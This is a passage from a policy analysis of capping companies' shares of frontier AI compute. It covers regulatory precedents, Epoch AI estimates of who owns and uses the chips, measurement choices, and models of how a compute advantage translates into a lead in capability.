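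The three caps were workable partly because the regulators already had the numbers. The FCC issues every spectrum licence and knows who holds it. Banks report their deposits to regulators every quarter, and ratings companies count the households in each television market. Nobody can buy a bank or take over a licence without the regulators' permission, so they could enforce a cap by refusing, which is much easier than breaking up a company afterwards. By contrast, a company that wants more compute can order chips from Nvidia and put them in its own data centre without asking any competition authority. The Diffusion Rule would have required approval, but only for exports.

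A company could also work out its limit under the spectrum cap years ahead, because the amount of spectrum in use changed only when the government released more. The world's total AI compute grows every month, and no company knows exactly how much the others have. A cap on compute shares would probably need a public body to publish the total at fixed dates, say twice a year, and to base each company's limit on the latest figure.

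### Whose compute counts together

The Diffusion Rule counted a company, its parents and its subsidiaries as one actor, so Microsoft and OpenAI would each have their own allowance. Under the 20 per cent ownership test in the FCC's old spectrum rule, Microsoft's 24 per cent stake would make all of OpenAI's compute count towards Microsoft's share as well. Amazon's and Google's smaller stakes in Anthropic would fall below the threshold. The FCC test would therefore treat similar partnerships differently, and Microsoft could avoid it by selling a small part of its stake.

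A broadcasting rule offers a better model for investors that are also suppliers. The FCC counts a company as an owner of a television station, even if its shares carry no votes, when it provides more than a third of the station's equity and debt and also supplies more than 15 per cent of its programmes. The reasoning is that money and an essential input together give influence that neither would give alone. An AI version would cover a cloud company that finances a lab and also supplies much of its compute, but the threshold would have to be lower than the FCC's to include Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

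It is harder to decide whether to count two companies together when they are exclusive partners but neither owns shares in the other. In the invented industry from the first section, Lab C rents 12 units from Firm B and 8 from Firm A. Suppose B and C signed a contract that gave B the right to all of C's models. They would have separate shareholders but a common interest, and there is a good case for counting them together. Their total would be 38 units, the 30 that B owns plus the 8 that C rents from A. A law that simply added the units one company owns to the units the other uses would get 50, because it would count the 12 that C rents from B twice.

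A broad definition would also discourage cloud companies from investing in young labs, as a separation law would. If several companies each held a large stake in one lab, the same chips would count towards each company's share, so the shares could add up to more than 100 per cent. That is not necessarily a flaw, since the purpose is to measure influence and two companies can both influence the same lab.

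### What to count

In the invented industry, a 20 per cent cap on ownership would put Firm A 5 units over the limit and Firm B 10 units over, while Lab C could rent as much as it liked. A 20 per cent cap on use would not affect A or B, but C, exactly at the limit, could grow only as fast as the industry. A cap on use is better suited to stopping one developer from pulling ahead. A cap on ownership is easier to administer, because chips rarely change owners, but who uses them can change from hour to hour.

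A cap on compute use could limit either hardware or total operations, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* treats the two separately. A company can respond to a hardware limit by running the same chips for longer, and to an operations limit by looking for methods that need fewer operations. A lab whose chips are idle half the time could in principle double its work without adding to its share of hardware, so a hardware cap would be looser for companies that had left their chips idle more often.

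Any unit will also become outdated. The Diffusion Rule counted only chips above a certain performance, so a company could have gathered weaker chips without adding to its total. Total processing performance measures how fast a chip calculates but not how fast it fetches data from memory, which often matters more when running finished models. If chip designers changed the balance between the two, the official figures would become a less accurate measure of real capacity, much as the discount for UHF stations became outdated. The law should let the regulator revise the unit, perhaps every year.

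### Setting the percentage

The percentage at which the cap is set determines the minimum number of actors that could hold all the compute. A 20 per cent cap guarantees at least five, while a 39 per cent cap guarantees at least three. Whether five is enough depends on what the cap is for. Five might not provide much safety if three of them could agree to work together, or if one were much better at turning compute into capable models.

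Drafters also have to decide whether to set the initial cap below what the largest companies already hold. Google, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, would be over an ownership cap of 20 per cent on the first day. A cap of 30 per cent would affect nobody at first, so companies would have less reason to fight it. But lawmakers may raise a limit once companies pass it, as happened in television, where Congress chose the 39 per cent figure to fit two companies that had already exceeded the previous limit. A cap that starts above everyone's share and then falls on a published schedule might avoid both problems, but it would give companies years to lobby for a delay.

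A company can also go over a cap without doing anything. If a large competitor scraps its old chips, everyone else's share rises. The television law of 2004 dealt with a similar case by exempting owners that passed 39 per cent only because the population in their markets had grown. For compute, a grace period of a few months would probably be enough, as long as the company bought no more compute in the meantime.

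### What happens above the limit

The mildest penalty is to stop the company from adding chips until its share falls to the cap. In the invented industry, Firm A holds 25 units of 100 and would fall to 20 per cent once the total reached 125. If the world's compute doubled every year, that would take about four months. Firm B, with 30 units, would need about seven. Since the industry is growing so quickly, a freeze might achieve most of the reduction without forcing any company to sell chips. But it would have to cover replacements as well as additions, or a company could swap its old chips for much faster ones.

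A ban on mergers alone, like the one for banks, would do little. Banks often grow by buying other banks, but the big technology companies mostly get their compute by ordering chips.

A forced sale would work faster than a freeze, and its effect would depend on which chips the company sold. Firm A would presumably sell 5 of the 15 units it rents out, so its own lab would lose no computing power. The buyer would also have to be under the cap, so Firm B could not buy them. If Lab C, already the largest developer, bought them, it would depend less on the companies it rents from.

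Forced leasing suits a cap on use, since the company keeps its chips but has to let others run their work on them. Under a 20 per cent cap, a developer that owned and used 25 of 100 units would have to rent out 5. It would still control those machines and could take them back when the leases ended, or sooner if it was willing to break its contracts. A lab that expected to gain a decisive lead soon might think the damages were worth paying. The law would have to set long minimum terms and let courts quickly order the company to honour them. Even then, the customers would be relying on a competitor to keep the machines running.

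## Who holds how much frontier AI compute today, and how is a share measured?

A cap on compute shares requires a figure for every large actor's share, but no official source provides these figures. The best public ones come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company accounts, analysts' research and data centres' power capacity. They are reliable enough to rank the main owners of chips but much less reliable on who uses the chips. The definition of a share often affects the figure more than the error in the estimate does. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's share of AI compute was close to zero, about 11 per cent or about 28 per cent, depending on the definition.

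### Who owns the chips

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was a quarter of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then. Almost 4 million of Google's were TPUs, the chips it designs for itself. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports the same data, puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at about 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million.

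Epoch AI puts the combined share of these five hyperscalers at 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. In the Substack newsletter announcing the finding, it gave rounder, lower figures of about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight points, so the rise is better established than the share itself.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, comes next with about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's two large data centres in Memphis hold about 550,000. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent of the world's compute. Epoch AI cannot divide the remaining sixth or so among owners. It includes chips held by dozens of smaller cloud companies, chips in projects sponsored by foreign governments, and an unknown number smuggled into China. This gap hardly matters for a cap of 20 per cent, because even a single company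 that secretly owned all of it would be under the limit.

Newspapers often quote shares by chip designer, which differ from shares by owner. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's chips made up 62.5 per cent of the computing power shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's 25.4 per cent. Nvidia sells nearly all of its chips, so a cap on ownership would barely affect it.

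### Who uses them

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers use for research, training and inference. The table gives the median estimates in H100-equivalents and, for 2025, the range that Epoch AI thinks is 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI labs of Google and Meta.

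| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together, the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share depends on how many of the world's chips were running. Chips take time to reach a data centre and begin operating. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay averaged three months, and about 12 million if it averaged six. Assuming the three-month delay, the five labs used about 38 per cent of the world's operating AI compute.

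In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held 20 to 30 per cent of AI compute, that the labs of Google and Meta together held roughly 15 per cent, and that all five held less than half. The September medians for the first three are 22 per cent with the shorter delay and just under 30 with the longer one, both within the May range. Most of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller AI developers, companies running free models such as DeepSeek's, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

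### How fast the shares are moving

The five labs' combined compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Anthropic grew fastest, by a factor of nearly six, and SpaceXAI kept pace with the world's total. The figures for 2024 are rougher than those for 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry.

Developers' share of the world's compute can rise quickly even if their compute grows only a little faster than the total. Epoch AI imagines two leading developers that together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their combined share grows by a third every year, to 36 per cent after two years and more than 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI doesn't offer this as a forecast, since the two would run out of other people's chips to take over and could then grow only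 as fast as chip production.

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter alone, close to its total for 2025. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of xAI's two Memphis data centres, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the data centre's owner and Anthropic as its user. Based on the December 2025 fleets, the contract would raise Anthropic's share of the compute used by the five labs from 19 to 24 per cent and cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to about 5, without changing the share of compute that each company owns.

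Ownership is changing more slowly, and the direction is less clear. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, which would tend to spread ownership out. But You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That equals 40 per cent of all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, though some of those chips may have gone to Anthropic, which has started buying TPUs.

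Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If the total also settles at that rate, an owner with a 25 per cent share that bought nothing for a year would end the year with 10 per cent. A regulator that relied on year-old figures would therefore badly misjudge the share of any owner whose buying had sped up or slowed down.

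### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

The ownership estimates start with sales. Nvidia publishes its data-centre revenue, and dividing this by the price of each type of chip gives a rough count. Nvidia also reports the share of that revenue that comes from its largest customers, usually about half, without naming them. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI adjusts their figures to fit the companies' capital spending. For example, the analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's spending just as Meta was rushing to build AI data centres. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

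Big customers also get discounts, so a dollar of their spending buys more chips than average. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of sales and get a discount of *d*, the average price is (1 − *hd*) times the full price, and theirs is (1 − *d*) times. They therefore get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, they get 3 to 6 per cent more chips per dollar.

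Estimates for other owners are easier to check. CoreWeave publishes the power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI used this to estimate how many chips the company has and how much revenue they should have earned in 2025. The revenue estimate was $4.93 billion, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Google's chips are harder to check, and the likely range for its TPUs alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those figures is about 7 per cent of the world's total.

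The estimates of use rely on different evidence for each developer. OpenAI is the only one that has published its power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this figure into chips. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, counting its part of the server and network equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt can thus power about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales each year and estimates that its capacity equaled 1.74 million H100s. A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending by the going rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The gap between the two methods was wider for the end of 2024, when they gave 384,000 and 506,000.

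The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute in 2025. Its capacity may have arrived late in the year, or its chips may be cheaper, since many are Amazon's and Google's own designs. Data centres offer some independent support for the estimate. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a second one in Mississippi probably serves Anthropic too.

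Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute by multiplying several uncertain numbers. It starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes 69 per cent of them were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, though it is unclear whether she was counting power, money or computing speed. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 per cent of the cloud half, where businesses pay to use Gemini, and 57 per cent of the other half. That makes 46 per cent overall, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates the compute of Meta's lab in a similar way, and calls the assumed split "vibe-sy".

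These ranges are too wide for a regulator to enforce a cap. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from about 6 to 16 per cent of the world's working compute, so a regulator with the same evidence could not tell whether the lab had broken a 15 per cent limit. It is also unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind used more compute at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI explains that ownership rankings are more certain than the published ranges suggest. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error in that total shifts the estimates for all of Nvidia's customers in the same direction. Two customers' ranges can therefore overlap even when it is fairly certain which of them has more.

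The biggest gaps are in the data on compute use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers, so it leaves out the leading Chinese labs, and it also omits the in-house labs of Microsoft and Amazon. No developer publishes an audited account of how it divides its compute, though such accounts would settle most of the guesses about Google and Meta.

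### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI's unit compares chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Trainium2, the Amazon chip that Anthropic uses in large numbers, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. This measure works fairly well for training, where calculation is usually the slowest step, but less well for inference.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the chips have to read the model's stored numbers from memory, along with intermediate results saved from the conversation so far. A chip with a fast processor and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Large models also run on many chips at once, which have to pass data to one another. AI agents make the problem worse because they carry out long tasks and build up very long conversations. SemiAnalysis describes how the saved results fill the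 chips' fastest memory, so the system has to move them to slower storage or other machines and back without delaying the answer.

Epoch AI has built a second measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index, and its results differ considerably from those based on 8-bit computing power. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian technology site's report on the work, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73 per cent of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only half of the 8-bit computing power.

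The choice of unit can change a company's share a great deal. A GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and an H200, an older chip, counts as one. If one company owned 100,000 GB300s and another owned 253,000 H200s, each would hold 50 per cent of their combined H100-equivalents. But a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200 on the new index, so by that measure the first company would hold 76 per cent of the total.

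The new index also has problems, because it assumes a particular task, in which the model handles a conversation of 262,000 tokens and about 1,000 new ones per request, and ignores differences in software. When Epoch AI tested it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output. A regulator would do better to publish shares in both units than to pick one, because a company far ahead on either could be a concern.

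### Three ways to count one lab

In the invented industry from the first section, Lab C's share depends on how it is measured. Lab C owns no chips and rents 20 of the world's 100 units, so its share is 0 per cent by ownership and 20 per cent by use. The three frontier labs together use 35 units. Of that total, Lab C has 57 per cent, Firm A's lab 29 per cent and Lab D 14 per cent.

Real companies' shares vary just as much depending on how they are measured. The table shows the compute each company owns as a share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. It also shows the compute its lab uses, first as a share of the 16 million in operation and then as a share of the 6.1 million used by the five labs combined.

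| Company | Owns | Its lab uses, of all working AI compute | Its lab uses, of the five labs' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 10% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 17% | No estimate | Not included |
| Amazon | 13% | No estimate | Not included |
| Meta | 11% | 6% | 16% |
| SpaceX | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenAI | About 0% | 11% | 28% |
| Anthropic | About 0% | 7% | 19% |

Only Google would exceed a 20 per cent cap in the first column, and no company would in the second. In the third, OpenAI and Google would exceed it, with Anthropic just below. A law that set the cap at "20 per cent of AI compute" without saying how to measure the share would leave the most important decision to a regulator.

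The narrow total is better suited to the worry about a decisive capability lead, since a developer has to get ahead of other developers, not of companies using chips to run social media feeds. But somebody then has to decide who counts as a frontier developer. If a fourth lab using 5 units joined the list in the invented industry, Lab C's share would fall from 57 to 50 per cent even though it kept all its chips. A company near its limit would have a strong reason to argue that more of its rivals belonged on the list. The total of all AI compute is harder to manipulate, but it makes a leading lab look small. OpenAI's share was 11 per cent, though it had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI.

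The ratio between the largest user's compute and the next largest's avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the total. At the end of 2025, the median estimate for OpenAI was only 10 per cent above the one for DeepMind and about 46 per cent above the one for Anthropic. A law could cap that ratio, though the leader's limit would then depend on how fast its closest rival grew.

### Hard cases

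A lab's models sometimes run on compute that a partner uses for its own business. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on its own chips. Until a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI received 20 per cent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute; it now receives none of the revenue. Anthropic's models are also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic pays for the compute and counts the sales as its own. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts, so it includes this compute for Anthropic and probably leaves it out for OpenAI. It makes up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's total and could add up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's. Adding the full 25 per cent would raise OpenAI's share of the five labs' compute from 28 to about 33 per cent.

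A cap based on who pays would be easy to evade. Suppose 8 of Lab C's 20 units answer customers' questions, and Firm B takes over that work and pays for the computing itself. Customers would notice nothing, but Lab C's use would drop to 12 units and it could rent 8 more for research. Counting chips toward the share of whoever can decide what they do next seems better. Microsoft's chips would then count toward Microsoft's share, because OpenAI cannot move them to its own research. The lab would still gain from a transfer like Lab C's, however, so the rule would have to treat it as a change in the lab's use for some period afterwards.

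Meta uses perhaps half of its AI chips for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI leaves these chips out of the lab's total. If they counted, Meta would have used about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI. Google, counted the same way and without the chips its cloud rents to others, would have used about 2.3 million. These chips can generally train language models too, and Meta's management could reassign them at any time. The advertising business earns over $200 billion a year, which is a strong reason not to reassign them, but a company that expected a decisive lead might accept the loss. Counting all the chips under one management is therefore the safer rule, even though it would also limit products unrelated to frontier AI.

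Some idle chips are in service but have no work at a given moment. Epoch AI counts these as used because it has no data on how busy anyone's chips are. Others are still in boxes or waiting for electricity. Early in 2025, many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems reportedly sat idle for months because of overheating. A cap should probably count chips from delivery, since otherwise a company could store them and switch them on all at once. The total then has to include everybody else's undelivered and uninstalled chips too. Dividing Google's 5 million purchased H100-equivalents by only the 16 million in operation would put its share at 31 per cent instead of 25.

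A company's contracts for unbuilt capacity can exceed all the compute it uses today. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's latest TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, with a gigawatt of them due in 2026. That gigawatt is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more compute than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. The chips would also make Anthropic a large owner of compute for the first time.

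But contracts are a poor guide to what a company has now. Meta had signed cloud deals worth perhaps $7 to $8 billion a year by late 2025, but Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that at most a third of Meta's CoreWeave capacity was running early in 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's count of Nvidia chips by operator, lists deployed chips, chips being installed and announced chips separately. A regulator could do the same and apply the cap only to chips that have arrived. Adding announced projects to the world total would lower every company's share at once, so a company near its limit could make room for more chips by announcing a data centre or encouraging another company to announce one.

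## Does a larger share of compute bring a larger lead in capability?

Even a regulator who could measure every lab's share of compute would need to know how much of a lead a larger share brings. A lab with four times its rival's compute would be about six months ahead, by a rough calculation. That estimate assumes that labs learn from each other and that being ahead doesn't help a lab pull further ahead, and researchers disagree about both assumptions.

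### What more compute buys

The basic measure of a language model is its loss, the average size of its error when it predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, along a curve called a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, in which *C* is the number of FLOP:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

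The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. At 10^24 FLOP the removable part of the loss is 0.204. Ten times the compute lowers it to 0.143, a hundred times to 0.100 and a thousand times to 0.070. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by about 30 per cent less. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that halving a model's error takes roughly 90 times the compute.

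It is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do, so Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72, which is about 4.5 points for a doubling and 15 for a tenfold increase. A lab that trained its last model with 10^25 FLOP would need 10^26 to gain 15 points, and 10^27 to gain another 15.

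### Turning a share into months

In the invented industry from the first section, Lab C uses 20 units of compute and Lab D uses 5, so C has four times as much. Suppose that everyone's compute grows fivefold a year, which is about how fast the largest training runs have grown since 2010. D will have as much compute as C has now once its own has quadrupled, and that takes a little over ten months. If *r* is the ratio between the two labs and *g* is the yearly growth factor, D catches up with C's present level after *t* years, when *g*^*t* = *r*. Taking logarithms gives the lead in years:

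lead = ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

Here that is ln(4)/ln(5), or 0.86 years.

Labs also keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of this software progress, which range from threefold to tenfold a year. If both labs benefit from threefold progress, D's effective compute (its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software) grows 15-fold a year instead of fivefold, and C's lead shrinks to six months. With tenfold progress, the lead would be about four months. The table gives the lead for other cases.

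| Ratio of compute | Compute grows 5-fold, no software progress | Compute grows 5-fold, software 3-fold | Compute grows 2-fold, software 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 15 |

Doubling the ratio always adds the same number of months to the lead. In the middle column it adds three, so a cap that halved Lab C's compute would take only three months off its lead. The last column matters for a long-term cap because if chip production slowed and compute only doubled each year, the same fourfold advantage would give a lead of nine months instead of six.

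*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast labs should move, reaches the same relation by starting from a delay and working out the share of compute. In the model, each lab's compute quadruples every year, and the leader spends half of its compute on improving its models. A lab that starts six months late can follow exactly the same path by spending a quarter of its compute on improvement.

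The formula assumes that the ratio stays constant, that both labs put the same fraction of their compute into building models, that capability depends only on effective compute, and that both labs get every software improvement at the same time. If C had private methods that made its compute twice as effective, the ratio would be 8 rather than 4 and the lead would be about nine months.

### How well compute has predicted capability

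Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They divided the scores into the parts due to compute, to progress that all developers shared, to each developer's own methods, and to the individual model. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the highest scorer in their data among models released up to September 2023. It accounted for 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the highest scorer among those released between July 2024 and March 2025. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, training compute rose almost 5,000-fold and the score, corrected for guessing, rose from 30 to 85 per cent.

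But those models came out well over a year apart. Labs competing at the same time have much more similar amounts of compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, the most efficient tenth of the main developers' models got at least 41 times as much out of each FLOP as the least efficient tenth. Differences that large can easily outweigh a threefold advantage in compute. Some of the difference arises because developers tune models for different purposes, and the compute figures for the largest private models are outsiders' estimates. The data also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field.

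A lab's rank by compute only loosely matches the quality of its models. With the middle column's growth rates, the medians for the end of 2025 would put OpenAI less than two months ahead of Anthropic and between four and five months ahead of SpaceXAI. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind looked behind both OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which an AI system programs by itself. Yet DeepMind had probably used about a third more compute than Anthropic. Meta's lab had used more than four-fifths as much as Anthropic and was still spending heavily to catch up. Some of Meta's chips were new, and a model comes out months after the chips that train it start running.

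Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a test with larger differences in compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. The average gap is 8 points, comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in effective compute, 8 points correspond to 3.4 times as much. The formula converts that to a lag of five and a half months, fairly close to the reported four.

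The difference in actual compute is larger. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group the AI Futures Project, estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent. That ratio implies a lag of seven to ten months. Followers probably trail by less than this because they can read published papers, hire the leaders' staff and study the leaders' models, and because the leaders use much of their compute to serve customers. But the four-month figure covers only released models, and leading labs use some of their models internally first, so the real lag may be longer than four months.

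The AI Futures Project also estimates that the United States has five times China's compute, but it expects China to stay only three to six months behind through 2028. This is mainly because many companies share each country's compute, so the national total is a poor guide to how much the leading lab has. What a state could gain by pooling that compute is a separate question.

GPT-5 is the clearest exception. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and it did much better on most tests even though it probably took less compute to train. GPT-4.5 had relied on sheer size. In the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, its less efficient use of compute cancelled nearly half of its gain over Llama 2 from being larger. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Meanwhile, OpenAI's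 total compute more than quadrupled in 2025. Judging by the size of its training runs, OpenAI would have seemed to be slowing down, but its share of the world's compute, which it also uses for experiments, was rising.

### Why a lead might fade

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually make large advantages in compute nearly worthless. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient, so the small developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year without extra spending. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

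If the two start level, the gap in loss grows for a little over three years and narrows from then on. After ten years the leader is using about 340,000 times as much compute, but the gap is less than half its maximum. Both models are approaching a loss of 1.7, the lowest either can reach.

Measured in time, the small developer falls further behind the leader even as the gap in loss closes. It reaches the leader's year-five level in about year ten and the leader's year-ten level in about year nineteen, so its delay grows by almost a year every year.

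Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap in capability must close on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100 per cent. On a measure without a maximum, the gap can last or keep growing. Which kind of measure matters depends on the use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the second kind. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. If a task has many steps, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, however small the error rate already was. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady fourfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 9 points for as long as the advantage lasts.

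Chess shows the difference between measures of capability that have a maximum and those that don't. A cheap phone can beat the world champion, so a better chess program has nothing left to gain against people, but it can still beat the phone. A decisive capability lead is more like a match between two programs, because the rivals have AI too. Measures with a maximum are better suited to dangers that begin at a fixed level of skill, such as a model good enough to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Having less compute only delays a developer in reaching that level.

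Pilz, Heim and Brown reach a similar view of diffusion in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They say better efficiency has an "access effect", which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets every actor reach higher performance with the compute it has. In their example, the largest investor in compute gains a capability first, and by the time a mid-sized investor gains it, the largest has moved on to something better. Diffusion limits how long the leader is the only one with a given capability, but the leader can stay ahead throughout.

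### Why a lead might grow

A lab with more compute can run more experiments. If it keeps the results to itself, its software improves faster than its rivals', and the effective ratio *r* rises every year. Automated research, as in Hadshar's scenario, would speed this up.

Published ideas can favour the larger lab too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study, led by Gundlach, which found that new algorithms for the main phase of training made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest models about 2.5 times. The formula treats software progress as the same for everyone, so it would understate the lead of a lab that trains much larger models.

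Cunningham and colleagues also work out when AI research would keep accelerating without more chips or staff. This would happen if the product of three quantities exceeded 1: how much software efficiency a given increase in research effort brings, how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and how many points a given gain in software efficiency adds. They put the first at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. Research would then keep accelerating if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15 per cent.

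Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since early 2025, each extra point a model scores has raised productivity by 9 per cent. They base this on a report by Anthropic's staff that its models made them four times as productive, and on the 16-point gap between the early 2025 model and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest in the calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, and they quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Feedback still helps the leader below the threshold, but each round adds less than the one before, whereas rounds would get faster and faster above it.

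*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows what a few months could mean near that point. In its model, quadrupling a lab's research compute only doubles its pace, but better AI also speeds up the research. An AI better than top human experts in every field does research ten times as fast as the first AI able to take over a lab's coding. The lab takes 18 months to get from the earlier AI to the later one, and is halfway there after about 15. A rival on the same path three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. The authors assumed these speeds rather than measuring them, but under any similar assumptions a steady lead in months becomes a growing lead in capability.

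One objection is that research needs compute as well as ideas. If AI systems produced a thousand times as many ideas but the lab had the same chips to test them on, progress might speed up by much less than a thousandfold. In the AI Futures Project's own model, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every worker as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold.

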